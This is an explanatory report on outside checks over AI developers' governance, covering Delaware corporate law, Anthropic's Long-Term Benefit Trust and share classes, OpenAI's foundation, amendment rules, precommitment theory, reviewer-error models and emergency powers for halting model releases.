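# Outside checks on AI developers' internal governance, and how their rules are changed

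## How an AI developer is governed, and what counts as an outside check

AI developers are companies and are governed much like other companies. Staff answer to a chief executive, who answers to a board of directors, which answers to shareholders. Some developers of the most capable models have added a trust or nonprofit foundation that chooses directors, a board committee on safety, and a safety framework, which is a published document setting out which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. All of this is internal governance. The company wrote much of it for itself, and the people it binds can often rewrite it. That is why there is interest in outside checks, which are bodies or rules that constrain a company and that its leaders cannot remove or rewrite alone.

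Strine (2025) makes a case for outside checks in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, drawing on his years of work on internal ones as chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies. He argues that sellers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline paid out profits to their stockholders for years and never fully compensated society for the damage. He compares competition without regulation to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the clean players are fouling by the second half. His examples come from other industries, and he offers no data on AI companies, but the incentive he describes, to release products early and leave others to bear the harm, doesn't depend on the product.

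### The layers, from the bottom up

The staff who test a new model and record what they find are at the bottom of the hierarchy. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post with a similar purpose. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a policy on reporting breaches of the framework and on retaliation against those who report them. Staff probably know more about a model than anyone above them, but they can act on that knowledge only by warning others, refusing to take part, or leaving.

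The chief executive hires and manages the staff, makes most decisions, and reports to the board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and normally acts by majority vote. It can delegate nearly all of its management powers to a committee of directors, but a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve any matter, other than the election or removal of directors, that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote. So a safety committee can have the authority to stop a release, but if that authority rests only on a board resolution, a later resolution can take it away.

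Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. But where the charter lets one class of shares elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause. This exception matters a good deal for AI companies, because a company can create a special share and give it to a trust, so that no other investor can elect certain directors or remove them without cause.

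Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to the money they invest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American share offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its own offering, the seven co-founders' company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Two of those co-founders are the chief executive and the chair of the board, so the people running the company largely control the shareholder vote that is supposed to hold them to account on these matters.

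That leaves bodies with authority over the company above or alongside its shareholders. Anthropic has a trust that elects a majority of its directors, and OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation that can appoint and remove all of its directors.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, a legal form for profit-making companies. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

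Directors can easily satisfy this balancing duty, because any informed and disinterested decision meets it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They owe members of the public no duty on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders with enough shares can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, going public lowers the threshold from $2 billion of stock to $2 million, which makes such a suit far easier to bring, though not necessarily easier to win.

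The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and how to measure progress, and no outsider has to certify the result unless the charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the minimum by promising annual publication and including a closing commentary from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it is still mostly the company's assessment of itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to anyone but stockholders for doing so. The company gave this weakness as its reason for adding the trust.

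### Which documents hold the rules

The layers exist because documents create them, and the documents differ a lot in how hard they are to change.

A charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It sets out the company's purpose and its classes of shares, and it can limit the powers of directors or stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing any change. Holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it, and if the amendment would damage the rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it too. A few small matters, such as a change of name, need no stockholder vote. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, compares the charter to a constitution and stresses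 that stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Drafters can also entrench a charter rule, which means making it harder to change than other rules. For example, if a charter requires a two-thirds vote for some action, removing that requirement also takes a two-thirds vote.

Bylaws are the working rules for calling meetings, choosing officers and setting the officers' duties. They may not contradict the charter. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* gives stockholders the power to amend the bylaws and allows the charter to give directors that power as well. If the charter does so, the board can rewrite a bylaw at one meeting.

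A trust agreement sets up a trust and specifies its purpose, its trustees and their powers. Its terms also determine how easily anyone can change it, and outsiders may never see those terms. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), searched Anthropic's charter for a way that stockholders could override the trust. Having found none, loops concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

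The safety framework is usually the easiest of the four to change. Corporate law requires no special vote to amend it, so unless another law applies, a company can use whatever procedure it has chosen. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework as voluntary. It issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. One of those revisions gave the trust more oversight, so frequent revision does not by itself show that the framework is weakening. But the document that deals most directly with dangerous models is the least protected from the people it is meant to restrain.

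### Three tests for an outside check

"Independent" is a loose word, and companies apply it to directors, advisers and consultants alike. Three questions get closer to what matters.

A check is internal if the company can remove it and outside if the company cannot. A body that the chief executive can dismiss, or whose role ends when the company declines to renew a contract, will tend to be lenient with the company. Protection from removal is a matter of degree, because a body may be safe from the chief executive but not from the board, or safe from both but not from a vote of stockholders.

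A body that checks an AI developer needs good information. Without it, even a body with large powers will use them late or wrongly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own word. In April 2026, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by giving its trust regular briefings, the right to request an external review of the reports, and the power to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

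Outside checks differ in whether they can compel a developer to act. Few bodies can order a developer to change course, but publishing a critical finding may embarrass it into doing so.

| Body | Can the company remove it? | Does it see what it needs to? | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Executives cannot, but whoever holds the votes can | Entitled to, though it leans on what executives report | Yes, it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
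| Trust or foundation | Only by the route in its founding documents | Depends on what the company must tell it | Usually the choice of directors, sometimes more |
| Regulator | No, though lawmakers can weaken it | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it order |
| Court | No | The evidence in a lawsuit, often long afterwards | Yes, but only once someone entitled to sue does so |
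| Auditor | Usually, by ending the contract, unless a law requires the audit | What the contract or law opens up | Rarely; it reports |
| Embedded evaluator | Usually, since the company grants the access | More than most outsiders, often close to what staff see | Rarely; it reports |

In this report, an audit examines whether a company's claims are true and its controls work, and is done by someone who does not run those controls. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

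In the table, those who see the most tend to be there at the company's invitation, while courts, which the company cannot control, see the least and see it last. A possible remedy is to combine access with independence, for instance through an auditor whom the company may not dismiss and who reports to a regulator with power to act. The board is the hardest to classify. It is part of internal governance, and it comes close to being an outside check only to the extent that someone other than the executives chooses its members and keeps them informed.

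### A risky release, and the powers that bear on it

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new model is much better than the last one at breaking into computer networks. The safeguards don't reliably prevent misuse, and a rival is about to launch.

The team writes up its results. At this point, an embedded evaluator could read the same results and object if the team plays them down. An auditor could check whether the team ran the tests promised in the safety framework, but neither the auditor nor the evaluator could hold the model back.

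At OpenAI, the decision then falls to the chief executive or a designee, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Any board could overrule its chief executive, provided it hears of the problem in time. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. That authority appears in an agreement with California's attorney general, so it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill alone.

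A trust that chooses directors is badly placed to act in the week when a company decides whether to release a model. It could replace some directors with people who would have decided otherwise, but by then the model may be out. Shareholders act even more slowly. A regulator could forbid the release if a statute gives it that power and somebody has told it what the tests found. Courts mostly get involved after the harm, when victims sue for damages or shareholders complain that the board ignored the public benefit. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence the decision beforehand if the likely damages are large enough. Strine wants companies to start out strictly liable for harm that their AI causes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

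Control of an AI company can mean any of three powers, which people often confuse. The first is the power to block a decision, as OpenAI's safety committee can. The second is the power to replace the people who make decisions. Anthropic's trust has this power, but its special share generally carries no vote on other stockholder business. The third is the power to change the rules themselves. Under Delaware law, only the board can propose a charter amendment, and in most cases only the stockholders can pass it.

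A body can hold one of these powers without the others. Blocking a decision takes effect immediately but affects only that decision. Replacing directors affects every later decision but takes time, and a clear legal right to remove someone doesn't guarantee that the removal will last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within four days. Changing the rules is usually slowest and has the widest effect, because whoever can amend the charter can abolish a veto or give the board seats to someone else. If a company creates a safety committee with power to stop a release, whether that power lasts therefore depends partly on who can vote to abolish the committee, and by what majority.

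### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can reveal a flaw in a design, such as two bodies that can each overrule the other, but they can't establish how often it will cause problems in practice. Charters, trust agreements and statutes define who may do what, but they don't show how people will use those powers, and much of the relevant paperwork is private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

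The record of past amendments shows which rules companies have loosened or tightened, and how fast. It is weaker evidence of why, since the stated reasons come from the company. Reports of actual confrontations, like the one at OpenAI, are the only direct evidence of how these powers are used, but there are few of them and the participants still dispute what happened. Audits and inspections can establish whether a control worked, but only in the places and on the days an outsider checked. Experiments and statistics from other fields cover many cases and sometimes include a proper comparison group, which the other sources lack. However, a rule that held up in banks or hospitals may not hold up in a company whose product changes every few months.

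## Theoretical arguments about final authority, emergency powers and changing rules

Lawyers, economists and philosophers debated how to check power long before AI companies existed. They wrote mostly about constitutions, central banks and committees, so their conclusions apply to AI developers only by analogy.

### Who oversees the overseer

A safety team can make mistakes or give in to pressure, so a chief executive oversees it. Chief executives have the same failings, so a board oversees them, and at some companies a trust chooses the board. Trustees are fallible too, so by the same reasoning someone should oversee them.

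A company has a finite number of bodies, so the chain of oversight can't go up forever. It may stop at a final authority, meaning a person or body whose decisions nobody else in the structure can overrule. It may run in a circle, so that each body answers to another. Or it may depend on something outside the company, such as a court or a statute.

A final authority inside a company can settle disputes quickly, but nobody else in the company can correct it when it is wrong. If several bodies check one another instead, each can be corrected, but they may deadlock. Relying on an outside body raises the question of who can correct that body. A regulator answers to a legislature, which answers to voters, and the arrangement ultimately holds because people accept it.

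A circle of checks can be weaker than it seems if an overseer gets its information from people chosen by the person it oversees. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) describes such an arrangement at OpenAI as of October 2024. The board could overrule the chief executive on safety, but it relied on the Safety Advisory Group to learn of problems. The chief executive appointed that group's members after consulting the board, and nothing in the company's framework protected them from removal.

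Caputo models his remedy on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. He suggests that the board ratify appointments to the safety group, that the group's members be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He still thinks public regulation is necessary, because he considers democratic oversight a better way to benefit humanity than companies regulating themselves.

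### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

A similar regress affects rules. An amendment rule sets who may change another rule, by what vote and after what steps. If no higher rule governs changes to the amendment rule, they can only be made under the amendment rule itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, asks whether a rule can govern its own amendment.

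The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross thought that it was not. His argument, which Suber reconstructs, treats a change in the law as a deduction. For a company charter, it would run like this:

1. A change to the charter is valid if, and only if, a majority approves it.
2. A majority has approved a new amendment rule, under which a change is valid if, and only if, two-thirds approve it.
3. Therefore the new amendment rule is valid.

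A change with 60% support is valid under the old rule and invalid under the new one. The new rule, which is the conclusion of the deduction, therefore contradicts the old rule, which is its first premise. A sound deduction can't contradict its own premises, so Ross inferred that an amendment rule can't authorize its own replacement.

The obvious reply is that the two rules are never in force together, because the old one expires as the new one begins. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) similarly argues that self-reference in legal change really represents the passage of time, which basic logic cannot express. Ross answered the point about timing by saying that keeping the rules apart prevents a clash between two laws in force, but the argument still derives one rule from another that is incompatible with it.

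Ross also objected to self-reference itself. According to Clark's summary in *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross held that an amendment article refers partly to itself, because it is part of the constitution whose amendment it governs, and that it is meaningless to that extent. Suber replies that this argument would also rule out ordinary amendments, because a meaningless clause couldn't authorize them.

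Suber concedes the contradiction but denies that it matters. Amendment clauses have been used to amend themselves in 47 of the 50 American states, and courts and officials treat the results as law. He explains this by arguing that legal authority ultimately rests on what officials and the public accept. Ross instead proposed that an unwritten higher rule authorizes such changes, but then nobody could ever change that rule. And if every rule needed a prior, higher rule to authorize it, no legal system could have started.

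Suber's theory also implies that a clause forbidding its own amendment will fail. Some theorists distinguish two kinds of unlimited power. A continuing power can do anything at any time except give itself up, while a self-embracing power can do anything once, including limit itself for good. British lawyers have used this distinction to debate whether the House of Lords could vote irrevocably for its own abolition. Suber doubts that any generation can bind later ones irrevocably, because later officials can stop treating the old limit as binding.

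Unlike a constitution, a company's charter is subject to state law, so a court can hold stockholders to an entrenched rule they come to regret. Entrenchment can therefore be firmer in a company than in a constitution, but it still holds only as far as people are willing to respect it. For example, OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but that was not enough to keep him out.

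Suber also describes a "see-saw" method of getting round a protected rule. If a system has two methods of amendment, its members can use each to change the other, alternating until they have the rules they want. For example, a safety committee might have to consent to any change in its powers, while the board can replace the committee's members by a simple majority. The board could then appoint more agreeable members and ask for their consent. So to judge how well a rule is protected, a lawyer has to look at every way someone could change it.

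### The case for binding oneself

People who make rules have to decide how hard the rules should be to change. Kydland and Prescott made the best-known argument for making change hard in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of two papers that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. They showed that a well-meaning policymaker who always does what is best at the time can get worse results than one who follows a fixed rule.

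One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, but once there are houses, its best policy is to build dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could credibly refuse to protect them, they would stay away, and the need for protection would never arise. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would invest less.

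The algebra for two periods is short. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the decisions that people make, and $S$ the welfare of society. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people respond to policy. The best plan sets the later policy so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

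A policymaker who decides again in the second period considers only the first two terms, because people have already made their first decision by then. The remaining term measures how expecting $\pi_2$ affected that decision. In the flood plain example, this effect is the houses that people would not have built. The two approaches agree only if this term is zero, meaning that expectations about later policy either did not change what people did earlier or changed it in a way that made no difference to welfare.

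This problem arises without short-sightedness or selfishness. The policymaker in the model takes the whole future into account, and Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem occurs even among identical households, whose goals don't conflict.

An AI developer that promises to stop if a model proves too dangerous faces a similar problem. By the time it has the test results, it has spent the money and signed up customers, and releasing the model with extra safeguards may look like the best option left. Investors and customers can foresee this, so they make plans that depend on the release, as people build houses on the flood plain, and those plans make stopping harder. A promise that the company can't withdraw on its own would change what they expect, and so might make stopping easier.

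The philosopher Jon Elster calls this kind of self-binding precommitment. His standard example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the traditional account, in which people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would make in a heated moment. Elster notes that many writers have seen constitutions as a nation's way of doing the same.

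But Elster came to doubt that comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. His doubt seems to apply even more to companies. A rule is self-binding only if it restricts what the people who made it could otherwise do, and founders who entrench their own voting power restrict future shareholders while leaving themselves free.

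### The case for staying free to learn

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, then begged them to let him go. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the sailors were supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is easy, since everyone knew what the Sirens did to ships. A board's choice is harder when a chief executive asks to loosen a safety rule, because the request might sound the same whether the executive has learned that the rule is useless or is under pressure to launch.

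In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should bind people now, and why a minority should be able to block amendments to it. AI developers face this problem much sooner. A safety framework might require a test that every new model passes, or omit a danger that nobody had thought of a year earlier, and entrenching the framework would make such mistakes harder to correct.

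Kydland and Prescott's argument is weaker when applied to AI, because in their central case the policymaker already knows the size and timing of each action's effects and so has little to learn by waiting. Nobody knows that much about the next AI model. But Kydland and Prescott also found that the best policy rule at the outset is generally not the one a policymaker would choose later, even if nothing has gone wrong. A company's wish to drop a commitment is therefore poor evidence that the commitment was a bad one.

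A developer can bind itself without fixing the outcome in advance, because a rule can make the decision depend on what people observe. For example, it could commit to a procedure that lets it loosen a safeguard only after producing a kind of evidence it named beforehand. The developer could still learn from new evidence, but it would have less room to decide under pressure what evidence justifies a change. How demanding that evidence should be is a separate problem, and the answer depends partly on how well reviewers can tell good changes from bad ones.

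### How many reviewers should have to agree

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz use a simple model of fallible reviewers to compare a hierarchy, where a project needs the approval of two levels, with what they call a polyarchy, where one reviewer can still approve a project that another has rejected. If each reviewer approves a project with probability $p$, it gets through the hierarchy with probability $p^2$ and through the polyarchy with probability $p(2-p)$. For $n$ reviewers, these become $p^n$ when all must approve, which engineers would call a series arrangement, and $1-(1-p)^n$ when any one of them can, which they would call parallel.

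Suppose each reviewer of a proposed rule change approves 20% of bad changes and 90% of good ones. These figures are made up, as nobody has measured such rates inside AI companies. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Bad changes passed | Good changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 81% |
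| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 48.8% | 99.9% |

Requiring all three reviewers to agree stops nearly every bad change, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring all three to agree works better than using one reviewer when the harm from a bad change is at least about 0.9 times the benefit of a good one. If nine proposals in ten are good, the harm has to be at least about eight times the benefit.

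Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to committees, which can decide without unanimity. With the figures above, a two-out-of-three vote passes more good changes than a single reviewer does and about half as many bad ones. When good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring unanimity is better than a two-out-of-three vote only if the harm from a bad change is more than about two and a half times the benefit of a good one. So unanimity suits changes that could do great damage, and a majority is probably better for routine revisions.

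These results depend on the reviewers making errors independently. If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, and the figures go back to 20% and 90%. Even if the reviewers think alike in only one case out of four and independently in the rest, they pass 5.6% of bad changes, seven times the figure for full independence.

Reviewers at an AI developer could easily make the same errors. A safety committee, a board and a trust may all read the same staff report, and if it omits a failed test, all three will miss it. A fourth reader would help much less than one reviewer who could rerun the test.

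The model also treats each reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, acknowledge that an organization's structure influences the errors individuals make within it. People who know that two others will check a proposal may read it less carefully. A company can also resubmit a rejected change. If each review is independent, a bad change with a 0.8% chance of passing a single review has a 7.7% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Limits on resubmission would help prevent this.

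### Easy to halt, hard to loosen

The same formulas apply to a halt, which is an order to stop training, internal use or release of a model. Suppose that each of three people has a 70% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can order a halt, they catch 97.3% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 14.3% of safe cases. If all three must agree, they catch only 34.3% of dangers. These figures again assume that their errors are independent. If all three always make the same errors, they do no better than one person.

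These results suggest that any one of several people should be able to stop a model, but that several should have to agree before the company loosens a safeguard. This is because the company can resume work a few days after a needless halt, but may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous release, particularly if outsiders have copied the model.

Needless halts also do harm, and dangerous releases may be rare. If one release in a hundred is dangerous, letting any one of three people halt a release is better than relying on one person only if a missed danger does more than about 34 times as much harm as a needless halt. A catastrophe seems to exceed that threshold easily, but mere embarrassment to the company might not.

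Under the same assumptions, only about 6% of halts would be justified. Staff who had seen fifteen out of sixteen halts prove unjustified might stop taking them seriously, and executives would have a decent argument for abolishing the power. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* collects objections of this kind to constitutional precautions in general. Critics have argued that precautions may be futile, create greater risks elsewhere, cause the harm they are meant to prevent, or be unnecessary because people can repair the harm afterwards. For instance, a cautious developer that halts too often could lose its lead to a careless one. The argument that harm can be repaired later is the weakest of these for AI, since some harms would be too large for any company to pay for.

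Keeping the first halt short limits the harm it does. One person might be able to stop a model for three days, and the halt would then continue only if a majority of the three voted to extend it. A majority would raise a false alarm in only 0.7% of safe cases, but it would catch only 78.4% of dangers if its members had learned nothing since the halt began. The three days are therefore useful only if somebody spends them investigating.

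### Who declares an emergency, and who ends it

An emergency power is authority to act outside the normal procedure for a limited time because of urgent danger. A small example is one person's power to order a brief halt that others must confirm. Theorists of emergency powers mostly ask who declares the emergency, who acts in it, who ends it, and what nobody may change while it lasts.

The Roman dictatorship is a favorite example in writing on emergency powers. Ackerman (2004) describes it in *The Emergency Constitution*. The Senate proposed that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator held vast military and police powers for up to six months and could not be renewed, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. By Ackerman's account,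 Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them broke the time limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without that limit, which fits Suber's view that such rules last only while people accept them. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* warns that scholars often cite the Roman office but seldom understand it.

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, contrasts two modern approaches to emergency powers. In the constitutional model, which descends from Rome, the constitution itself provides for a special regime meant to restore the normal order, not remake it. In the legislative model, lawmakers respond to a crisis by passing an ordinary statute that gives the executive extra powers. According to the paper, established democracies now mostly use ordinary statutes, even where their constitutions contain emergency provisions.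 Statutes are flexible, but they can outlast the crisis. A company has a similar choice between writing emergency powers into its charter beforehand and having the board grant them by resolution once trouble starts. A board that grants them by resolution could also keep renewing or widening them.

Ackerman, a law professor writing after the attacks of September 11, proposes a way to stop emergencies from becoming permanent. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators approved it for two or three months. A further two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. He calls this rising threshold a "supermajoritarian escalator." It works like a sunset clause, under which a power expires on a set date unless renewed, except that each renewal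 is harder to get.

Ackerman expects the rising threshold to affect behavior from the first day. An executive who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who want to end the emergency can support it at first, when a bare majority is enough to continue it, and vote against it later without looking weak. The rising threshold also gives the executive a motive to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and give those committees immediate access to all documents.

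Ackerman prefers this to a fixed limit. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of ninety days and a single extension of sixty, after which it ends whatever the circumstances. Ackerman thinks that ending emergency powers while the crisis continues tempts officials to break the law. South Africa comes closer to his scheme by requiring 60% of the National Assembly for later extensions. He wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact figures.

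AI developers could have two opposite kinds of emergency power, and Ackerman's escalator suits one better than the other. One is permission to set a safety rule aside, perhaps to deploy a model quickly against a cyberattack. The escalator fits this well, since the permission would lapse and the safety rule would return. The other is the power to order a halt. If continuing a halt took ever larger majorities, a small minority could eventually restart a dangerous model even though nothing had made it safer. It would make more sense to set a date for reviewing the halt and allow a restart only if the reviewers found the danger resolved. The reviewers would also need a deadline for their decision, because a needless halt could otherwise drag on.

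In either case, the amendment rule, the time limit, and the membership of the body that can end the emergency should stay fixed while it lasts. Otherwise the people holding emergency powers could use Suber's see-saw to make them permanent.

### Do emergencies escape rules anyway?

Some theorists believe that rules cannot constrain power in a real emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom Ackerman counts among fascist thinkers, held that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." On this view, it doesn't matter what the limits are, because whoever can set them aside has final authority. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the wider debate into legalists, who would constrain emergency powers by law, and extralegalists, who think that serious crises call for action outside the law.

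Ackerman attributes a more liberal version of the extralegal position to the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, who suggest that officials in a desperate situation might do better to break the law openly and seek approval afterwards. Courts would then not have to stretch the law to cover the officials' actions, and the bad precedent would not outlast the crisis. Ackerman answers that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may not stop when the danger passes. He also denies that terrorism threatens the survival of established democracies, so he sees no need to take that risk. This second argument may not apply to AI, since some of the dangers that developers themselves describe would threaten survival.

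*States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* argues against Schmitt that a state is never entirely subject to one person's will, however great the danger or extreme the emergency powers. Formal powers are only one of the things that direct and limit what people do. At an AI developer, a chief executive who declares an emergency still needs engineers to carry out the orders, and some may refuse.

Some lawyers who share Ackerman's worries criticize his scheme. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, call it brave but treat it as the most ambitious in a line of attempts to do the impossible. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. If panic leads politicians to grab or surrender power, it is hard to see why they would adopt a law that restrains them, or keep to it during a panic.

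An AI developer can partly avoid this trap by adopting emergency rules before an emergency and making them hard to repeal. A court may be able to enforce the rules against managers if any change requires a second body's consent, or if the rules are part of an agreement with a state official. But even an urgent court order may come too late, since a company can release a model in an afternoon. Time limits on emergency permissions therefore have to work without a judge. Staff who control the computers need to know when a permission has expired, and need the authority to refuse any order that relies on it.

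## What company charters and trust documents say about who has the final say

Anthropic and OpenAI each give a body other than their ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors. Anthropic's is a trust with no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation that owns about a quarter of the business. Neither body manages its company from day to day. Each body's power in a dispute depends on who can dismiss whom, and on who can change the documents that contain those rules.

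### The Long-Term Benefit Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust at the close of a fundraising round. Anthropic says it amended its charter to add a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds. Class T gives the trust only the right to elect some of the directors, with no share of the profits. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Each increase would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money.

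The charter also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions. loops gives two examples from the charter in force in October 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object, or to act through the directors they elect, but does not by itself let them block the action.

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic designed the trust to keep them financially independent of the company. Directors chosen by these trustees should feel less pressure to release a profitable but dangerous model than directors chosen by investors.

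Trustees who choose their own successors are hard for anyone else to correct. Anthropic dealt with this by letting a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Morley and his co-authors, who called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees."

The failsafe can be defended as a way to remove trustees who turn out to be foolish or corrupt, but it also means that investors, whose influence the trust was supposed to limit, could have the final say. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that nobody can assess the clause without knowing how large a supermajority it requires. This seems right, because stockholders would hardly ever reach 95%, whereas a few large investors might reach 60% between them.

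Another concern in the same critique is who can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and his co-authors gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but not to any representative of the public. If the trustees neglected the public interest, the people best placed to sue them would therefore be those who stood to gain most from the neglect.

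AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later supplied some of the missing information. Its author obtained the charter and its past versions from the state of Delaware and found the voting thresholds for changing provisions about the trust. The author considered these thresholds the only new information of moderate importance and wrote that the earlier concerns all still stood in some form. Anthropic has since amended the charter, so the thresholds may no longer apply.

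### Who votes on what since the share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimates it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The terms in this table come from the registration statement of 26 October. A final prospectus followed in November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
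|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
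| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders' voting share lets them choose who fills the other three. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if they were parts of one vote. The trust chooses most of the people who oversee management, the founders control nearly everything else that stockholders decide, and buyers of Class A shares control neither.

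"Founder" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The founders' company has seven members: siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Mann has no part in it, although Anthropic told the outlet that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder."

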